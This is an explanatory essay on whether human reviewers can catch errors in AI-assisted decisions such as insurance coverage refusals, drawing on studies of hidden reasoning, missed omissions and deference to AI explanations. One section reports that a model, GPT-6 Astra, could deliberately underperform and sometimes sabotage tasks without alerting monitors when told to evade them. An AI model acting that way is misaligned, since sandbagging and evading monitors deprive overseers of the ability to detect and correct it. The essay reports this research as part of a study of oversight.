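It is hard to tell how much the summaries lose. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries shown to users were a small fraction of the length of the hidden reasoning. Length is a crude measure, because a good summary can drop repetition and abandoned attempts without losing anything a reviewer needs. Anthropic maintains that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summarising model could easily leave out one illegible letter among forty pages, which is the most important detail in the chain of thought in the psoriasis case.

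Asking the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests. An insurer can still ask for a rationale, but the model then writes new text for the reader, which has the weaknesses that Young found in final answers.

Anthropic sends developers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back unchanged so that the model can continue a conversation. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. An insurer could therefore store the reasoning behind a refusal of coverage in a form that neither its physicians nor the patient could read. This weakens the suggestion that a patient might obtain a stored chain of thought under the US rules for employer health plans.

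An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has more choice about how much of the reasoning to keep. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a convention in which software returns the raw reasoning unless the developer excludes it. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in most chains of thought but in none of its final answers, so an insurer using that model would lose a lot of information by storing only the answers. It would still need a way to show its physicians the relevant line without making them read two pages for every request.

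### GPT-6 Astra and the value of the full text

The full text of a model's reasoning may itself become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, stated that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical documentation, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour. The same documentation calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

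OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The company stressed that the evidence of evasion came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

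None of these tests involved insurance claims, and a model that can conceal sabotage on instruction won't necessarily conceal that a letter was unreadable. The physician wouldn't see Astra's chain of thought anyway, so the decrease matters more to people and systems that can read all of it, such as OpenAI's own monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these monitors as covering chains of thought during internal use. A court or regulator that later obtained a chain of thought to check a rationale might learn less from it than from an older model's. The statement is also specifically about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI now recommends a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work.

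Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take this design further, until no one could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

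### What reaches the reviewer's screen

The organisation that uses the model decides what its reviewers see. An insurer may reasonably keep the screen short because physicians with many requests to review won't read a long text for each one. But whoever designs the screen has to choose what to omit before knowing which details will matter.

The physician's screen, for example, has no link to the pharmacy claims the model relied on. Suppose the claims begin two years ago, when the patient joined the plan. If the physician could open them, she might notice the start date and realise that they do not cover drugs the patient took before then. Without access, she sees an accurate statement that the claims contain one earlier drug, but she cannot judge how much that proves.

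The same problem arises with scoring models, which have no chain of thought. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag claims for suspected overpayment. The model adds up ten factors, and the office suspends payments if the total exceeds 1.5. The caseworker who reviews a suspension sees only the label "high risk" and the three factors that contributed most.

| Factor | Shown to the caseworker | As recorded | After correction |
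|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained bank deposits | Yes | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Recent change of address | Yes | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Late income reports | Yes | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Months in current job | No | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Six other factors combined | No | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| **Total** | **No** | **1.7** | **1.3** |

The three visible factors add 4.5 and the seven hidden ones subtract 2.8, for a total of 1.7, so the office suspends payment. But the claimant's record lists 10 months in the current job instead of the correct 18, and each month lowers the score by 0.05. Correcting the record changes that factor from −0.5 to −0.9 and the total from 1.7 to 1.3, which is below the threshold.

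A diligent caseworker could check the deposits, the address and the late reports, find all three correct, and uphold the suspension. She would see the same three factors, with the same contributions, if the job record were right. The explanation is faithful about these three factors, because they did raise the score by the stated amounts.

The screen also makes the case look less close than it is. It shows 4.5 points and the threshold is 1.5, so the claimant appears to be well above it, but the actual margin is only 0.2. If an error in a hidden record had raised the score by at least 0.2, correcting it would reverse the result.

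This model adds its factors together, so each factor's contribution is known exactly. Many scoring models combine factors in more complicated ways, and software has to estimate how much each one contributed. For those models, even the factors reviewers see may only approximate the model's reasoning.

### Which gaps the case file can fill

A reviewer with the complete file can sometimes reach the right answer without knowing how the model reached its own. The physician, for example, needs only the letter on page 31. The file is much less useful for finding out why the model recommended refusal, because it describes the patient rather than the model's computation. She also may not suspect that anything is missing, in which case she would have no reason to check the file.

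| Kind of gap | Example | Can the reviewer fill it from the case file? |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought omits an influence | A note of an earlier refusal sways the model | In part: she can find the note, but not learn whether it mattered |
| The answer does not depend on a stated reason | Deleting the reason leaves the recommendation unchanged | No: somebody has to rerun the model |
| The reasoning skips a step or selects evidence | The rationale ignores a failed treatment | Often, if she compares the full record with the rule |
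| The summary or rationale drops a detail | The remark about the faint letter disappears | Yes, if she reads page 31 and can make out the letter |
| The provider returns no reasoning | The summary setting is off | She can judge the case afresh, but not reconstruct the reasoning |
| The screen hides some factors | The caseworker sees three of ten | In part: she can check the records, but not their weights |
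| The screen leaves out evidence the model used | The pharmacy claims are in another database | No, unless she gets access to the database |
| Neither the model nor the file has the evidence | The patient never sent in a letter about the second drug | No: she has to ask the patient or the dermatologist |

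## Whether reviewers notice what is missing

The physician in the psoriasis case could fill the gap in the model's rationale by reading page 31, but nothing on her screen indicates that she should. She will look only if the rationale's three sentences, which are all accurate, seem incomplete to her. Experiments with planted flaws suggest that readers are much worse at noticing a missing step than a false one.

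### One missing step and 800 readers

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one case, which consisted of an image, a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict that the conduct was morally acceptable or unacceptable. For each of the 400 situations, some workers saw the right verdict and others saw the wrong one, according to the labels of the benchmark the researchers drew on.

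They started from chains of reasoning that two annotators had checked for gaps and errors. They left some of these clean and planted one flaw in each of the others:

- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- For a contradiction, they reversed the claim of such a sentence so that it clashed with an earlier step.
- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported.

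The researchers also randomly varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" or "obvious" in a confident one. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who flagged an error | Mean agreement (1–7) | Mean trust (1–7) |
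|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About six in ten people who read a reasoning chain with an omission reported no error. Deleting a step that the verdict depended on lowered average agreement by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.7 for contradictions and 0.8 for invented content.

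### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

The 39.4% depends both on how well readers can tell a chain with an omission from a clean one and on how readily they flag any chain. Signal detection theory measures the first separately from the second, as d′.

Imagine that every chain leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. Flawed chains have a curve of the same width but with a higher centre. The reader flags every chain that exceeds a certain threshold of suspicion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

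d′ = z(flag rate on flawed chains) − z(flag rate on clean chains),

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. A reader who flags clean and flawed chains equally often has a d′ of zero. Lowering the threshold raises both flag rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

For omissions, z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.155) is −1.02, so d′ is about 0.75, compared with about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for inventions. Being more suspicious would not have made participants as good at distinguishing omissions from clean chains as they were with the other errors. With a d′ of 0.75, flagging 69% of omissions would have meant also flagging about 40% of the clean chains.

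These d′ values are calculated from the published rates; Park and colleagues do not report d′. The rates combine judgments from different people, each of whom judged one case. If people have different thresholds, pooling their judgments tends to make d′ look lower than it is for a typical individual.

The wording of the question may have lowered the result for omissions too, since someone who notices a missing premise may not think of it as a "factual or logical error". The researchers didn't vary the question for people, but they did for an AI model that judged the same chains:

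| Instruction to the model | Omissions flagged | Clean chains flagged | d′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for factual or logical errors, as participants were | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Given definitions of the three flaws | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Told to check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the flaws made the model far better at distinguishing the chains. When told to look for a missing premise, the model caught even more omissions, but mainly because it flagged chains more readily, and its d′ fell. A definition might also help people, though this experiment cannot show that.

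A confident tone made participants less likely to flag an error. The flag rate was 50.4% for hedged wording, 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident. After controlling for the type of flaw, confident wording lowered the odds of a flag by about 39% compared with neutral. Average agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues describe the three flag rates as averages over flawed chains, but the rates almost certainly include clean chains too, because the average is 58% over the three flaws and 48% when clean chains are included. Part of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms. However, the researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also led participants to miss real gaps.

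### About one right flag in five

Most of the chains in the experiment were flawed, which would be unusual in an office that had chosen its model carefully. Suppose that 10% of cases contain an omission, the rest have no flaws, and reviewers flag both kinds at the same rates as the participants did. In 1,000 cases, they would flag 39 of the 100 with an omission and 140 of the 900 without. Only 39 of the 179 flags, about 22%, would be correct.

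The organisation also learns little when nobody flags a case. Of the 821 unflagged cases, 61 (7.4%) contain an omission, compared with 10% of all cases.

This is only an illustration, because the 10% is an assumption and the flag rates come from online workers who judged moral scenarios. Reviewers can also flag a gap without overriding the decision. A physician who suspects a gap may open the record, find that the refusal is correct and uphold it, in which case a mistaken flag takes only a few minutes of her time. A reasoning chain with an omission can still lead to the right output.

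### Missed omissions and reliance

Park and colleagues also counted how often people missed a flaw and still relied heavily on the model (rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7). This happened in 27.5% of trials with an omission, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with an invention. An appendix splits the omission trials by verdict and gives rates of 42% and 35%, which cannot average to 27.5%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the rate is highest for omissions under either set of figures.

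Omissions led to more misplaced reliance because more people missed them. Among people who missed a flaw, its type made little difference to how many relied heavily on the model. Dividing the percentages above by the share of people who missed each flaw shows that about 45% of those who missed an omission relied heavily on the model, compared with 47% of those who missed a contradiction and 39% of those who missed an invention.

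Across all the flawed chains, people who reported no error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for clean chains. Those who flagged an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. The researchers did not assign people to notice or miss a flaw, so this comparison cannot show whether noticing an error lowered trust. People who already distrusted the system may have been quicker to report one.

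### Omissions in ordinary model output

Models often leave things out of their explanations, which makes it more serious when reviewers miss omissions. Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, classify the flaws. Omissions were the most common type for the models as a group, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains profiled. *FaithCoT-Bench* had similarly found that skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithful reasoning.

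It is less clear how often omissions occur. The same method found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains, so the 56% to 68% is more plausibly a share of the flaws than of all chains. Even the 23% may be too high, because the classification instructions led the judging model to flag 20% of clean chains in the wording test. However, when two annotators checked some of the classifications, agreement was 92%. The ranking of the flaws is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many explanations contain one.

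A model used as a second reader doesn't reliably catch omissions either. When six models were given the same question as the participants, they caught between 30% and 68% of omissions, but between 70% and 94% of contradictions. The researchers also ran one such check five times on each of 50 chains per condition. It caught every contradiction in all five runs, but missed 58% of the omissions every time.

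### Six layouts of the same reasoning

If readers miss gaps in plain text, a clearer layout might help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting reasoning with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the reasoning for problems in arithmetic, logic and general facts. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the chains of reasoning. Each participant looked for errors in one problem, shown once in each format.

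| Format | Preferred overall | Flagged an error in a correct chain | Found the planted error | Agreement on the key step (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 0.30 |
| Chain chosen by majority vote among five | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 0.26 |
| Ordered sub-questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 0.19 |
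| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 0.11 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the planted error most often and raised the fewest false alarms. Sub-questions also helped them locate errors but led to the most false alarms. Participants still named the sub-question format most often as the best for critical evaluation.

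These differences are based on few answers. The 26% and 22% for overall preference represent 13 and 11 people. Lim and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 out of 26 answers and 5 out of 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats, so they did not test all the formats in quite the same way.

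Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, so their 95.5% success rate should be compared with the 69.0% and 66.3% for contradictions and inventions, not with the 39.4% for omissions in the moral scenarios. Participants could choose "missing reasoning step" when asked what kind of error they had found, but it was never the right answer. The task was also easier because the chains averaged fewer than four steps, many of the answers could be worked out independently, and participants saw the same problem six times and could compare versions.

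The last column of the table is more relevant to omissions. It shows how far participants agreed on which step led most directly to the answer, measured by α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. α did not exceed 0.37 for any format. For the step that introduced an important supporting fact or rule, α ranged from 0.05 to 0.48. If readers cannot agree on which visible steps matter, they probably also disagree about which missing step should have been included.

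### A map of the reasoning

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, turned long chains of thought into interactive diagrams. A second language model divides the text into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarises each one. Readers click on a phase to see its parts and click again to read the original words. The researchers compared two such diagrams with plain text in a study of 18 people from a university mailing list, who each used all three.

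The diagrams made the reasoning easier to follow. Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2, versus 1 for plain text. With one of the diagrams, they also reported significantly lower workload. Seventeen of the 18 preferred a diagram.

But the diagrams did not help them judge whether the answer was correct. Participants judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the other. The problems were so easy that participants had almost no room to improve. Felder and colleagues also planted no errors or omissions, so their results concern how well people understand what the model wrote, which they can do without noticing that something is missing.

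A diagram could even make a gap harder to find. In the psoriasis case, the remark about the faint letter would be two clicks down, under another model's summary, which might not mention it. The physician might instead notice a large block labelled "verification" and feel reassured. In the study, some participants became more doubtful when they saw how often the model had rechecked its work, but most said understanding the process made them more confident.

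### Birdwatchers and wrong explanations

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with non-experts, which none of the experiments above did (XAI stands for explainable AI). Its 136 participants identified birds in photographs. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each participant named the bird in 12 photographs, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The AI's answer and its explanation were each right in half of the cases, independently of each other.

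An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. Some participants saw written explanations, and a wrong one might describe a grey head on a species that doesn't have one. Others saw three supposedly similar photographs, and in a wrong explanation at least two of them showed birds of other species.

The experts showed higher relative self-reliance than the non-experts, meaning that they more often kept a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. But among experts who saw photographs, this rate was 57% when the explanation was wrong and only 29% when it was correct. The experts apparently took mismatched photographs as a sign that something was wrong. When all three photographs showed the species that the AI had wrongly named, they had no such sign, and most gave up their correct answer.

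This resembles the insurer's rationale, which fits the refusal perfectly even though the refusal is wrong. A reviewer who relies on finding flaws in the explanation is unlikely to catch a mistake that is explained coherently.

Written explanations had a much smaller effect. Experts kept their right answers 9 percentage points more often when the text was correct than when it contained an error. A mistake in a sentence about plumage may be harder to notice than a photograph of the wrong bird, or the experts may have relied on what they saw and paid little attention to the text. The wrong explanations Spitzer and colleagues selected contained false details or mismatched photographs, so the results provide little evidence of how well experts notice omissions.

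### Why gaps go unnoticed

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking it against the evidence. An omission leaves no text to check, so the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then notice that part of it is missing.

Readers also tend to supply the missing part themselves. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and most everyday arguments are enthymemes. In the psoriasis case, the model's rationale is that the claims contain one earlier drug and the rule requires two. A refusal follows only if the claims include every drug the patient has taken. That premise is false, but the physician may add it without realising.

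Park and colleagues suggest that gap-filling may explain the low flag rate, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that some participants may have thought the deleted step too obvious to state. Those participants did nothing wrong if the step was true and everyone knew it. Gap-filling becomes dangerous when the reader supplies a premise that the evidence doesn't support, and the experiment did not distinguish between these two cases.

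Agreement with the verdict is another proposed cause. The idea is that people who like a conclusion read the reasoning less carefully. The experiment offers a partial test, because the researchers controlled whether the verdict was right:

| Reasoning | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
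| Invention | 51% | 78% |

People flagged far more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in reasoning chains that had none. For omissions, d′, which measures how well people distinguished flawed chains from sound ones, was about 1.25 when the verdict was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. More careful reading should have raised d′, so it seems more likely that people disliked the verdict and inferred that the reasoning must contain an error somewhere.

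The comparison is imperfect, though. Participants who saw apparently sound reasoning lead to a wrong verdict had some reason to suspect an error, so not all of the 27% are false alarms in the ordinary sense. The groups also averaged only about 100 people, so the 4% represents about four of them. Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

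Agreement matters for review even if it affects only how readily reviewers flag omissions. A reviewer is least likely to flag an omission when the output looks right to her, and a wrong output can look right because of that omission. The physician who has seen only one earlier drug agrees with the refusal, so she has no reason to look for a second.

The third explanation is effort. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only if it takes little enough effort. Some flaws take much more effort to find than others. The physician could check in seconds whether the three sentences contradict one another, but she might have to read forty pages to establish that they leave out nothing important, and she cannot know in advance whether she will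 find anything.

Laziness probably explains only part of why reviewers miss omissions. Park and colleagues report that flag rates stayed stable when they excluded people who had answered quickly. Most of their participants also missed the omission even though all the evidence was in one image and a short text, which took far less effort to check than reading a medical record.

### From online workers to a physician with a case file

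A professional reviewer differs from these participants in ways that could make omissions either easier or harder to notice.

The main advantage is knowing what a complete argument looks like. A coverage rule lists the conditions for approving a drug, whereas no rule lists the premises that a moral judgement requires. An experienced physician would probably notice if the model's rationale left out one of those conditions. The wording test also suggests this, since the judging model found far more omissions once it had a definition. When instructed to look for a missing premise, it caught more omissions than contradictions, so omissions need not always be the hardest flaw to find.

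That knowledge helps less when the rationale covers every condition but overstates the evidence for one of them. The insurer's rationale addresses the number of earlier drugs but omits that the claims may not go back far enough and that one letter was unreadable. To suspect either problem, the physician needs to know how the insurer's data and the model work as well as how to treat psoriasis.

Working conditions may also make professionals less alert than the participants. Each online worker read one case and answered a direct question about whether the reasoning contained an error. A physician reads many cases and may only have to uphold or override each decision. If nearly all the rationales she has seen were sound, she may expect the next one to be sound too. But she is responsible for real decisions, which gives her a stronger reason to check.

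Of these experiments, the bird study comes closest to testing expertise. Experts were better than non-experts at keeping their right answers, but a coherent set of photographs still misled many of them. Unlike clinicians reviewing a case, they worked from a single image, had no file to consult, and made no decision that affected a patient.

The broad difference in how often reviewers miss each flaw seems likely to hold for professionals who receive no special instructions, because it appeared in both people and AI models and follows from what readers can see of each flaw in the text. The percentages are much less likely to hold, and physicians could miss more or fewer than 60% of omissions.

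A physician who reads the full record can also correct a wrong output without noticing that the explanation left something out, and her detection rate then depends on how well she reads medical records. The caseworker who sees three of ten factors cannot recompute the score from the file, so she relies much more on noticing that the explanation is incomplete.

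## When reviewers defer to the model

Even if the physician in the psoriasis case reads page 31 and makes out the name of the second drug, she still has to decide whether to override the refusal. She may defer to the model despite having the missing evidence.

Several experiments have followed people through to this final decision. In some, researchers kept the recommendation the same and varied only the explanation, so any change in people's willingness to disagree must come from the explanation.

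### Holding evidence that the model lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Every candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A hidden formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined the right decision. Participants and the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to work out the pattern from the same ten past decisions.

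For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only scores for education and experience, which were also the model's only inputs. For the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it. The researchers had tuned the task so that the model would be more accurate than people without the personality score and less accurate than people with it. Participants first decided on each candidate alone, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

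A third of the participants saw only an animation with the words "AI is thinking" and no reasoning. Another third read one argument for the recommendation, and the rest read three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without the third score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with the third score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
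| Gain in accuracy from the third score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the third score well and agreed with the model less once they had it. But seeing reasoning raised agreement by about four points when participants had the best grounds to disagree, and their extra knowledge improved their accuracy less than it did for participants who saw no reasoning. Brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects, so an insurer can't count on short rationales to avoid the problem.

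These participants had already given their own answers and knew what the model was missing. The result therefore doesn't fit two common explanations for deference: that people anchor on the first answer they see, and that they don't realise what the model is missing.

Each accuracy gain compares the second set of candidates with the first, so it depends partly on how accurate a group was at the start. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the model had the same information. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started from a higher level and had less to gain. Their higher starting accuracy, rather than worse decisions later, may account for some of the 3.2-point difference between no reasoning and extensive reasoning. The agreement figures don't have this problem.

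Participants also didn't read Gemini's raw chain of thought. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model condense it into three reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, they asked for the first sufficient argument, with a clear decision at the end. In their published example, the candidate scores 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief version argues against hiring because the company once turned down somebody with the same experience and much better education. But the company also hired somebody with that better education and even less experience, which only the extensive version mentions.

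The experiment therefore tested reasoning that was partial and one-sided, like the reasoning on the physician's screen. People might react differently to a raw chain of thought full of doubts and second attempts. Chen and colleagues add that experts could be harder to sway because they trust their own knowledge, or easier to sway if the reasoning uses the jargon of their field.

### When deferring is the better bet

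Giving up one's own answer for the model's is often sensible. Take a decision with two options, a model that is right with probability a and a reviewer who is right with probability b, and assume that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

If the model is right 90% of the time and the physician 80%, the model is right in 69% of their disagreements. A physician who knew nothing else about a case would do best to always defer to the model.

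Once she has read in the letter that the patient took a second drug, she may be 99% sure that the refusal is wrong. Replacing 0.80 with 0.99 in the calculation lowers the probability that the model is right to about 8%. The model's general accuracy hasn't changed, but her evidence about this patient now outweighs it. Participants in the hiring experiment were in a similar but less extreme position when they had the third score.

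Whether agreement with the model is a failure depends on what the reviewer knew. Reviewers may be right to agree often with a good model, so an experiment has to show that they kept agreeing when they had reason not to.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that came closer to real review than hiring imaginary candidates for a few cents. It took place at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 real proposals about health equity should go through to the next round. They screened some proposals unaided, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers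 call a narrative. Their earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes 72 of the evaluators as experts, meaning staff, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the other 156 as community screeners.

The researchers have since revised their account. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, recommendations without a narrative improved decision quality. Recommendations with a narrative did not, although evaluators complied with them more. In the 2025 version, both kinds of recommendation improved on unaided screening and the narrative added no further benefit, whereas on the newest reading it cancels the recommendation's benefit.

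"Quality" here means agreement with a panel of four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so the panel's verdict is a reasonable benchmark but could be wrong. The article also reports that evaluators who worked unaided agreed with the model 54% of the time, while those who saw a recommendation, with or without a narrative, agreed roughly 75% of the time.

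The 54% is a baseline because those evaluators never saw the model's recommendation and matched it only by reaching the same conclusion themselves. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 21 points and removed nearly half of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

The increase in compliance from narratives was probably concentrated in some of the recommendations to reject, which would explain why both totals are about 75%. Wright reports that evaluators with narratives were particularly likely to follow such recommendations. In the earlier paper, the narrative made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators with a narrative followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those without one. Experts and non-experts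 reacted alike.

As a result, evaluators rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for overriding a mistaken recommendation, so their detection rate fell. The researchers attribute this to evaluators reading the narrative instead of checking the proposal. Mouse-tracking data in the earlier paper fit this explanation, because evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds overrode it more often. But evaluators chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the recommendation may have looked harder because of their doubts.

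Like the riskiest cases at MIT Solve, the psoriasis refusal is a recommendation to reject, backed by fluent text. But whether the patient has tried two drugs is a factual question, and the narrative had no measurable effect for factual criteria. Refusals that depend on whether a treatment is "medically necessary" leave more to judgement, so a persuasive rationale may do more damage in those cases.

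### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, also found that people deferred more to the model when its mark was too harsh than when it was too lenient. The researchers asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The mark was too harsh for exercises with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, then asked all of them for their own mark.

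The outcome was the difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| The mark of 5 was | Average distance, labelled human | Average distance, labelled AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 22%, after adjustment for the teacher's age, training and other characteristics. The raw difference was 0.20, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

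Even so, teachers ended up further from the fair mark on the lenient exercise than on the harsh one, whoever had supposedly graded it. The interval for the lenient exercise is also wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh exercise. A combined analysis of both exercises gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the two effects differed significantly.

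Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people see strictness from an AI, but not leniency, as a sign of competence. The teachers had rated the grader on five qualities. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

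This explanation doesn't fit the teachers' ratings well. If teachers left harsh AI marks in place because they thought the grader was more able, the AI label should have raised their opinion of the grader. But they rated the AI below the human colleague in both cases, though by less when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice. The finding about direction is better supported than the explanation for it.

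Reviewers deferred even when there was a clear sign of error. Teachers could have corrected the error just by counting the right answers, but on average they corrected about half of it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people advised by a biased AI made more mistakes on an easy visual task than unassisted people did. Task difficulty therefore can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice.

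The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The researchers detected no effect among teachers who were older, less highly qualified or less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so they are weak grounds for choosing reviewers by age or degree, but they count against assuming that staff who are confident with technology will be the best at checking it.

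No pupil's mark depended on the answers. Real marking brings ambiguity and tiredness, which Goulas and colleagues think could make teachers either more reliant on the AI or more independent of it. The direction of an AI's errors may also affect reliance only among people who care about the difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task, and the type of error the AI made had no detectable effect on their willingness to follow it. The researchers suspect that their participants, unlike physicians, saw no difference between a missed disease and a false alarm.

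### Explanations that invite an override

The explanations described so far made people more compliant, but others make them more suspicious. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at the University of Texas had an AI system guess from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and asked participants whether to override each guess. The explanations highlighted job-related words for some participants and gender-related words for others.

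Participants who saw the gender words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by the Texas McCombs business school. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* adds that neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate than people who saw none. Participants who saw the job-related words often assumed that the system was free of gender bias and overrode it less, even where bias might have been present.

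An explanation can therefore raise both the detection rate and the false override rate. If an organisation measured its reviewers' independence by how often they override the model, it would rate the gender explanations a success, even though the explanations did not improve decisions.

The experiment also shows that whoever chooses what an explanation highlights has considerable influence over the reviewer. A system may use words that look relevant to the job as proxies for gender, and an explanation that shows only those words will reassure the reviewer.

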